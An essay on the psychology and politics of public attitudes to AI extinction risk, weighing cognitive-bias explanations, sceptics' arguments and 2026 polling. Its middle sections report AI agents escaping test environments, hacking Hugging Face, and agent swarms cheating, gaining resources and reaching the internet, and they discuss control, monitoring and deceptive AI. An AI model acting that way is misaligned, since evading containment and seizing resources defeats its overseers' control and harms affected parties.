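Feelings do not grow in proportion to numbers. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This is called scope neglect, and the usual explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil, however many the question mentions. Later surveys have often found some response to scale, but rarely a proportional one. In one that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk of death 600 times as large. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with large sums of public money.

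*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought that the step from 80% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from no deaths to 80%, because only extinction destroys the whole human future. Of the participants who ranked the outcomes this way, 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States agreed with Parfit that extinction was uniquely bad.

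Other participants, chosen at random, answered altered versions of the question:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder that survivors could go on to a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that the future will be long and very happy | 77% | 67% |

*Share who considered extinction uniquely bad*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the deaths of those now alive and overlook the long term unless something reminds them of it. The results were similar in the United States and Britain, so the finding looks solid. But it is poor evidence that people are indifferent to extinction. In an earlier survey of Americans by the same team, 78% called extinction bad, and on average respondents felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. Someone who thinks the first 80% of the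 deaths are the worst part of extinction still has strong reason to want to stop an AI catastrophe.

A gap does appear when people have to set priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American respondent put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. Yet they thought the chance would have to reach 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

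Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked some participants to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Starting with the smaller disaster cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that scope neglect had been keeping it high. But these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In a separate experiment, a short course in weighing probabilities against stakes didn't raise the priority of extinction either. Those who took it even thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12%.

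People's priorities apparently do not follow directly from the probabilities they state, but their ranking is easier to defend than it looks. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people over a century amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year. Car crashes and other road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, and about 60 million people die each year in total. Anyone who counts only people now alive, and thinks better healthcare could prevent a tenth of all deaths, or six million a year, should put healthcare above extinction and extinction above car crashes. Many philosophers who put extinction first do so because they give great weight to future generations, which is a moral judgement that people can reject without making an error.

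### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and people respond by clinging to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. In the founding experiment, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) asked 22 judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. The judges who had just written about their own deaths set bail at $455 on average, and the others set it at $50.

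*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers the same defence. People notice the slogan because it is stark, then dismiss it and hold more tightly to their existing world view. If so, the warning would strengthen their attachment to the present order.

Hundreds of experiments once seemed to support the theory, but its replication record is now poor. Klein and colleagues (2022) had 17 laboratories repeat a classic experiment in which thinking about death had made American students favour a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. With about 1,500 participants, they could not reproduce the effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, the headlines about extinction made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. If reminders of death made people dismiss the danger, the headlines should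 have had the opposite effect.

### Preferring what already exists

Status quo bias is a preference for an existing arrangement because it exists. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 with a questionnaire given to nearly 500 students. Some students imagined inheriting cash and chose among several investments. Others chose among the same investments but imagined that most of the inheritance was already in one of them. Students were more likely to choose an investment if they imagined already owning it. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios with more than 600 Americans and found the bias in three, but not in the one where people chose the colour of a car.

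Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argue that people treat the existence of something as evidence that it is good. They and a colleague told people that acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. The older people were told it was, the better they thought of it. In another experiment, Americans found the torture of terrorism suspects easier to justify if they read that their country had practised it for decades. Much of the published support comes from Eidelman, Crandall and their collaborators, so the idea needs more independent testing.

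The system of sovereign states is centuries old, and hardly anyone alive has known another. If a 2,000-year history can improve the reputation of acupuncture, the age of the state system presumably could improve its reputation too.

What counts as the status quo is less clear in AI. A campaigner sees it as a race between companies, which a halt would change. For Denise, the garden centre owner in Ohio, a halt would keep life roughly as it is, and superintelligence would be the change. Status quo bias could therefore make people like the idea of a halt but dislike the international inspectors needed to enforce it.

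### Depending on the system

System justification theory holds that people are motivated to see the social system they depend on as fair and necessary. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed it in 1994 in a theoretical article about stereotypes. They argued that even people whom a system treats badly may defend it. Most of the experiments came later.

When Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009) led Canadian students to feel that an institution had great power over their lives, the students became readier to see its existing policies as the way things ought to be. Using five studies of energy, the environment and the economy, Shepherd and Kay (2012) described how people who felt that an issue was beyond their understanding felt more dependent on the government and so trusted it more. They then avoided unwelcome news about the issue.

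AI seems to fit this theory well, because few people understand it and everyone depends on somebody else to control it. If Shepherd and Kay are right, Denise would trust whoever is in charge of AI if it baffled her, and would turn off the radio when the news about it was bad.

Other psychologists dispute how much dependence explains. The idea seems to imply that the poorest and least powerful people should often be the system's strongest defenders, and some early studies reported that they were. Mark Brandt (2013) checked this in surveys of more than 150,000 people around the world and found that, on average, disadvantaged people supported the system either less than everyone else or about as much. Jost replies that the theory predicts the effect only in some circumstances. Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2018) argue that no special motive is needed to explain such support, since people may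 back a system because they hope their own group will rise within it. A simpler problem with the experiments is that telling students how much a university does for them may just give them a reason to think well of it.

### One claim that unsettles many others

If Denise reads that a brand of patio heater catches fire, she can take the heaters off the shelf without changing her mind about anything else. But the claim that AI requires a new world order conflicts with many things she already believes. She may think that her government could protect her in an emergency, that no company could legally build something likely to kill everyone, that Americans should make their own laws, and that new technology usually improves life. She has also planned her retirement assuming the world will still be recognisable in 20 years.

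In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine described this kind of connection as a web of beliefs that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience doesn't fit, we have some choice about which belief to give up, and we usually try to "disturb the total system as little as possible". For Denise, the smallest change is to decide that the man on the radio is exaggerating. That means revising one belief about a stranger, while agreeing with him would mean revising a dozen about her country and her future.

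Quine did not think this caution irrational. If a dozen well-supported beliefs count against a surprising claim, the claim deserves suspicion. But people will also need a great deal of evidence to accept such a claim when it is true.

Some of Denise's beliefs also tie her to other people. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective reasoning for judging facts in ways that keep us in good standing with our group. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed 1,500 Americans a fictional scientist with excellent qualifications. People with egalitarian values were much more likely than individualists to call him a real expert when he warned about climate change, and less likely when he played the danger down.

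Later research has weakened part of Kahan's account. He had found that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their own side, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such link in a large American probability sample. Other critics point out that someone who thinks a claim is false has an honest reason to doubt the expert who makes it. The experiment with the scientist cannot easily distinguish this kind of doubt from doubt that comes from loyalty to a group.

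Disliking a proposed remedy can apparently make people doubt the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014) gave Republicans the same scientific forecast of global warming with different solutions. When the solution was government regulation, 22% accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The samples were small and the subject was not AI. If the effect carries over to AI, campaigners who say that only a new world order can save humanity may be leading some listeners to doubt the danger.

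### How well the explanation fits AI

None of these experiments was mainly about AI catastrophe. Schubert et al. and Coleman et al. came closest, but they asked about extinction in general and mentioned AI only as one possible cause. The experiments on growth were about epidemics, and those on dependence were about governments and universities. Applying these mechanisms to AI is therefore an inference, and it is safest for exponential growth bias and status quo bias, which have replicated well.

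The polls support the idea that people can know of a danger without feeling it. Far more Americans say they are concerned about AI than said in 2023 that they worried about it much in daily life. The availability heuristic also predicts that frightening incidents will raise concern, and concern did rise during 2026.

System justification fits less well. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively, although the theory predicts that people who feel dependent and confused will trust those in charge. Their unease about AI in daily life has barely changed since 2023, even though they now rely on it more. A defender of the theory could answer that people can despise every politician and executive and still never imagine doing without states or companies. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test.

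Everyone is supposed to share these mechanisms, so they can't by themselves explain why worry about AI is so much more widespread in the United States than in South Korea. They also don't explain who resists the argument. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post by someone who works on AI safety and has studied cognitive biases, reports that ordinary people are surprisingly easy to convince and that machine learning experts are much harder, perhaps because they want to defend their field or a "comfortable worldview". This is one person's experience, but it fits Quine's picture, because researchers have many more beliefs about AI to rearrange than Denise does.

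### Biases among the worried

Sceptics can explain the fear of AI in the same way, and can draw much of their argument from Yudkowsky's chapter. Adding details to a story can make it seem more probable, though each detail can only make it less so. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an example from two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. The other estimated the probability of the break alone, and gave a lower figure. This is the conjunction fallacy, and a vivid month-by-month account of an AI takeover could convince readers for the same reason. Films may have a similar effect. Journalists mention *The Terminator* as if it were a past event that might happen again.

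People also tend to judge a technology's risks and benefits by whether they like it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Hearing about a technology's benefits makes people think it is safer, and hearing about its risks makes them think it is less useful. This may lead enthusiasts to overlook the danger from AI, but many more Americans dislike AI than love it, and the heuristic could be leading those who dislike it to overestimate the danger.

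Overconfidence also affects both sides. In one study, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to a factual question, and they were wrong 43% of the time. Yudkowsky says he once gave AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and he calls that forecast "complete gibberish". His certainty about everyone dying, in his 2025 book, may be overconfident too.

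He warned against using knowledge of biases to accuse opponents. Learning about biases can make people reason worse if they only look for errors in arguments they dislike, and almost any unwelcome truth will resemble some known error. He advised first showing that an opponent has the facts wrong, because psychology cannot establish how often asteroids hit the Earth. We can call a student's guess of 15,000 cases an error because the right answer is about a million, but we have no such answer for the chance that AI will cause extinction. Anyone who calls either side biased is therefore assuming much of what they need to prove.

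Status quo bias, at least, has a fairer check, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) call the reversal test. If Denise opposes giving international inspectors more power over dangerous technology, the test is to ask whether she would like them to have less, for example over nuclear material. If she rejects both changes, she needs to explain why today's arrangement happens to be the best one. If she can't, habit probably explains much of her opposition. But she may reply that inspectors can check uranium but could not reliably find a hidden AI project, and someone would then need to tell her whether that is true.

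## The view that the public has good reasons to doubt

Denise's objection that inspectors could not find a hidden AI project is true or false regardless of her biases. Many of the public's doubts are like this and deserve an answer on their merits. Some are about the danger and others are about the remedy.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed case against the danger is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its abilities to keep growing. But they think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies, as they have with other powerful technologies.

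They first argue that technology spreads slowly. A new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Epic's software for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

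Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea that a very intelligent AI would outwit everyone. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that AI tools give people more of it too. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence could not simply talk its keepers into releasing it. Its keepers could also restrict its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other software.

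In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give such a system the opportunity. They expect its owners to try it on small errands first and shut it down if, for example, it stole paperclips from a shop because that was quickest. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that other AI can help to solve.

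The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, rejects most of this. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without making its goals safe. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this would not make AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories also would not protect people from an AI that escapes while its makers are still testing it.

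### How the argument fared in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

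They also became less confident about control. In their 2025 essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now say that control is an unsolved problem that urgently needs investment. But they still think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from able to cause serious harm when people discovered them. If AI systems always misbehave clumsily before they can misbehave skilfully, society will have time to respond. The worried reply that a system good enough at hiding would give no such warning, and the clumsiness of the 2026 agents doesn't show whether they are right.

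Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling the agents in these incidents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. That may be so, but the agents still did things their makers had not authorised.

Sceptics who doubted what AI could do have been the most wrong. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting contest put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI did so in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. Williams cites the research organisation METR, which judged that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice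 their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably explained most of the current acceleration.

Newport (2026) still argues, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Nobody has built one, so he may be right. But his confidence that it is many breakthroughs away is harder to share after a year in which AI made so many.

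Doubts about how fast society will change have held up better. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario forecasting AI up to 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, he was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he conceded. Narayanan noted in 2026 that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still need human engineers and it is unclear how much software has improved for users. He does see a danger in AI building its own successors without people, and thinks governments could usefully regulate this.

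Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough should not count against their thesis, because the thesis is about AI's effects and not its abilities. Their position is therefore consistent with the Riemann proof, but it is also hard to refute. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will transform the world, but not on the direction. He says that none of these arguments is decisive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that people who are worried might be right.

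### Earlier predictions of catastrophe

Many predictions of disaster have been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. Governments have also overreacted to new technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that encryption would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption now protects online banking. AI has also had false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that, as of September 2025, the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

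Someone who has lived through a dozen such warnings has a reason to discount the next one, and a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and we know nothing else, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Suppose Denise can list 50 predicted catastrophes, none of which happened. The formula gives 1/52, or about 2%, for the next one. She can reasonably think the new alarm is probably false, but 2% is a high chance of everybody dying. The formula also treats all alarms alike, though a warning from people who build the technology deserves more weight than a preacher's date for Judgment Day.

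The record of past warnings is a particularly poor guide to extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that humanity has survived so far. It is a better guide to smaller disasters, which leave survivors, and warnings of those have sometimes been right. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19. Other warnings look false only because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing old software before 2000, and few computers failed when the date changed.

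A better reason to dismiss an alarm is that someone has checked it and found little danger. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, begins with the physicists who were about to test the first atomic bomb in 1945 and wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they could trust the result because scientists understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for AI, so nobody can calculate whether a superintelligence would kill us.

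### What a layperson may conclude when experts disagree

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments, and the experts they might rely on give probabilities from practically zero to 99%. A doubter could reason as follows:

1. I can't judge the arguments about AI and extinction for myself.
2. When I can't judge a question, I should accept what the experts agree on.
3. The experts do not agree about this one, and I have no good way of telling which of them are right.
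4. When experts are divided and I can't choose between them, I may keep to my ordinary expectations.
5. I ordinarily expect humanity to survive the coming decades.
6. So I may go on expecting humanity to survive.

The first three premises are plausible for most people. The conclusion is reasonable too, and many worried experts would accept it, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% also expects humanity to survive.

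The fourth premise does not support Denise if she goes further and concludes that she can ignore the danger, because disagreement among experts is itself information. Suppose she asks ten of them. One says 50%, four say 5% and five say 0.1%, so the average is about 7%. Even if she gives the experts only a tenth of the weight and gives the rest to the assumption that nothing will happen, she is left with 0.7%, or about one chance in 140, which is a risk she would not accept when putting her grandchildren on a plane.

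A 5% chance that AI kills everyone could justify expensive action even if we count only people alive today. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose a policy would cut the chance from 5% to 4%. Among 340 million Americans, it would prevent 3.4 million expected deaths. At the department's figure, that is worth about $44 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

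A doubter will say that this sum depends entirely on the 5%, which has no foundation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to estimate a probability: counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or working from an exact model, as a poker player does. Neither is possible for AI, so the figures are personal judgements that vary enormously. If the true figures were ten thousand times smaller, the same policy would be worth $4.4 billion, enough to justify a good deal of research but not to justify halting an industry.

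Philosophers call the worst form of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you decide by multiplying the probability by the reward, a large enough promise will always persuade you to hand it over. Anyone who follows that rule can be exploited by whoever invents the biggest stake. The doubter sees campaigners doing the same thing with extinction, especially when they add trillions of future people to the total.

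Yudkowsky coined the name, and people who worry about AI mostly agree that we should not let tiny probabilities dominate our decisions, but they deny that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Rob Bensinger, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky's, says that he would not make AI a major priority if catastrophe were very unlikely. Those who worry about AI can also point out that having no foundation for a probability is not a reason to act as if it were zero, because zero has no better foundation than 5%.

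Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it was zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out a collision. On this view, governments should respond to the fear of misaligned AI with research, and with measures that help whether or not the fear is justified. The AI Futures Project objects to setting speculative risks aside in this way.

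The asteroid is a poor precedent for setting a risk aside, because astronomers took the 2% chance of impact seriously until they had ruled it out. They also had years to keep observing the asteroid before it could hit in 2032. Nobody can promise that research on AI will give an answer before somebody builds a superintelligence.

### Tyranny and surveillance

People who accept that AI is dangerous can still think the proposed response would do more harm. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on intervention. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure.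 They fear that such powers would keep growing, and ask supporters where they would stop, for example whether they would ban AI models that anyone can download or prevent researchers from moving abroad.

A global authority raises the same fear on a larger scale, since people who dislike it could not move to another country to escape it. Bostrom, whose essay imagined the surveillance tags, shares much of this concern. He mentions despots and a captured world government, and he accepts that building the means of total surveillance creates a risk even if the builders never intend tyranny. He suggests dividing control of such a system so that several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use it.

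People worried about AI reply that a treaty needs nothing like the tags. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of chips and data centres, and almost nobody owns thousands of advanced AI chips. This is a good answer for now, but it may not last. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years, a system that once took 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, too few for the treaty to require even monitoring. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and would ban the research that leads to better methods. The authority would then have to police what scientists study and publish, which is much closer to what the doubters fear.

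### Large companies, China and lost benefits

Some people also suspect that safety rules would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, fears that a handful of them will use the fear of AI to lock everyone else out. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises industry "prophets" who say superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep us safe from it. Licences do tend to favour firms with large legal departments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration is itself unsafe, because a flaw in one model would affect everything built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many Windows machines.

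This is a stronger objection to licences than to a halt, which would stop the largest companies first, but even a halt would leave today's best models with their current owners. Still, companies can profit from a rule that the public needs. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that AI leaders may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

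How much people fear losing an AI race to China depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone. Both conclusions follow from their premises. If Denise thought superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, she would hardly care which country built it. If she put the chance at 2%, she might reasonably fear a Chinese lead more. A treaty that included China would remove the dilemma only if inspectors could detect cheating, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the most advanced systems within months.

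Safety restrictions can also weaken defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. Doubters can cite this as a strong example of a safety rule that backfired. A supporter of a halt would reply that nobody would have needed to defend against such agents if companies had not been racing to build them.

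Finally, a halt could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. If more advanced AI could prevent 5% of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a 20-year halt would result in 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. These totals are so close that a small change in either assumption could reverse which is larger. People worried about AI say that doctors could keep using the AI they already have, and that extinction, unlike a delay in finding cures, would be permanent. Doubters answer that a global tyranny could be permanent too.

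### Who has to prove what

Bensinger thinks many AI researchers ask for the wrong kind of proof, because they consider it cautious to assume that AI will have modest effects until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. But a cautious prediction can lead to a reckless decision. Yudkowsky once illustrated this with a toll bridge. The accountant estimating its revenue should assume half as many drivers as expected, while the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. On this view, the people building a possibly lethal technology have to show that it is safe, not just that "we might all be fine."

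Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify doing so. They regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Another reply to Bensinger is that many scientists distrust long chains of abstract reasoning, however high the stakes, because it has so often gone wrong.

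Building superintelligence and forbidding it would both impose a risk on people who did not agree to it, so neither side can put the burden of proof on the other by definition. It makes more sense to require stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome and harder to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and more research, which need little evidence because they would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. An international authority with the power to close laboratories and punish states needs much stronger evidence, as does a company's decision to let AI design its own successors.

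The events of 2026 strengthened the case of those who worry about AI, at least on ordinary regulation. The two best-known sceptics admit they were too confident that companies would take adequate care unprompted, which makes that view harder to defend. But corporate carelessness is a reason to regulate companies, and it does not show that a world authority would be competent, honest or possible to remove.

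### Whether AI safety is a closed world view

People who campaign about AI risk often say that everyone else is ignorant or biased. Critics, some of them within effective altruism, say the field itself is biased because it attracts people who already fear AI, who then become senior, choose which research to fund and teach newcomers to start from the same assumptions. People who share those assumptions see rising test scores as evidence of rising danger, but the scores show this only if higher scores bring power and power brings harm. Someone outside the field who is not alarmed by the scores may understand them and reject the assumptions.

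However, many people who work on AI safety say only that catastrophe is likely enough to be worth preventing, and they worry about war and pandemics too. As a group, they also predicted AI's progress better than most of their critics did, which would have been unlikely if they were closed to evidence, though Kokotajlo's errors about society suggest where their blind spots may be.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their own position a world view too, and observe in their guide that contradictory world views can each seem almost self-evident to the people who hold them. The reactions to the summer's incidents support this. In a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of agents that worked together to cheat, gain resources and reach the internet. Many security specialists saw the same agents as evidence that companies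 had neglected basic precautions.

Both descriptions are accurate, so people will need other evidence to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor have worked with the *AI 2027* team on a list of points they agree on, and have joined efforts to find measurable signs that would show which side is right.

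## The view that people agree but have nearer worries and no way to act

Many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity but put it well down their list of concerns. In The Argument's poll from early summer 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI.

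Of the 3,008 voters in the sample, 27% expected extinction, and 25% expected it but didn't list AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2%, or roughly 60 people, who expected extinction and listed AI, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of the sample listed AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining voters. Rounding alone could put the 7% anywhere from 4% to 11%, so people who expected extinction may have been no more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a top issue. If newly persuaded voters behaved like those who already expected extinction, a campaign that convinced the entire country would raise the share of voters listing AI from 6% to about 7%.

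This is the best evidence that belief is no longer the main obstacle, but it could also mean that most of the 27% don't really believe what they told the pollster. Someone who seriously expected her children to die in an AI catastrophe would presumably name AI as one of her top two issues. But a person can sincerely expect extinction and still choose other issues, because she thinks it is 200 years away or that no politician could prevent it. The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since it would also cover a voter who ranked AI third.

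### AI in the issue rankings

AI also ranked near the bottom in other surveys from before the summer's alarms. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts to choose the one issue that Congress should make its top priority. One percent chose AI, compared with 15% for government corruption. Senior congressional staffers had a similar impression of voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them expected the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be.

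In July, the Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% named government ethics and reform, and fewer than 4% named AI.

By October, the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown and the midterm elections were weeks away. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives the same order, with 50% of registered voters calling the economy "extremely important" and 50% saying the same of healthcare. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026)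 reports that 30% in Gallup's polling called the construction of data centres extremely important. It also cites an October survey of 1,119 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote.

| Survey (2026) | What people had to do | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
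| Navigator Research, May | Choose one top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption 15% |
| The Argument, May–June | List their top two issues | 6% | not reported |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Name one issue in their own words | under 4% | Economic issues 29% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes, October | Rate the importance of issues | 30% (data centres only) | Iran 47% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Say which issues mattered most to their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |

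In the May and July surveys, each person could give only one answer, so people named AI only if it came before everything else in their lives. In October they could pick many issues, so the table does not show that AI rose from 1% to 35% in five months. Even when people could pick many, AI came last of the five issues that EconoTimes lists from the AP-NORC survey, far behind the Iran war at 64%.

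Polling by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, suggests that AI is a rising political issue but still a minor one. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI rose in importance over a year more than any other issue the firm follows, and overtook guns, climate change and abortion. It still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

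### Data centres, jobs and extinction

Much of the concern about AI that pollsters record is about data centres. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. Republicans were less opposed than Democrats, but more of them still disliked such officials than liked them (44% to 14%).

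Fewer people oppose data centres in general than oppose one nearby. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. A month earlier, 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. The two polls covered different populations, but the 20-point gap suggests that many people object to the location more than to the industry. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, interviewed a Virginia Republican who wants the computing power to keep America competitive. He worries about the electricity it uses but does not appear to object to AI itself.

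Jobs are the other large concern. In the Blue Rose poll, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest worry about AI is losing his job. He imagines "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate day and night.

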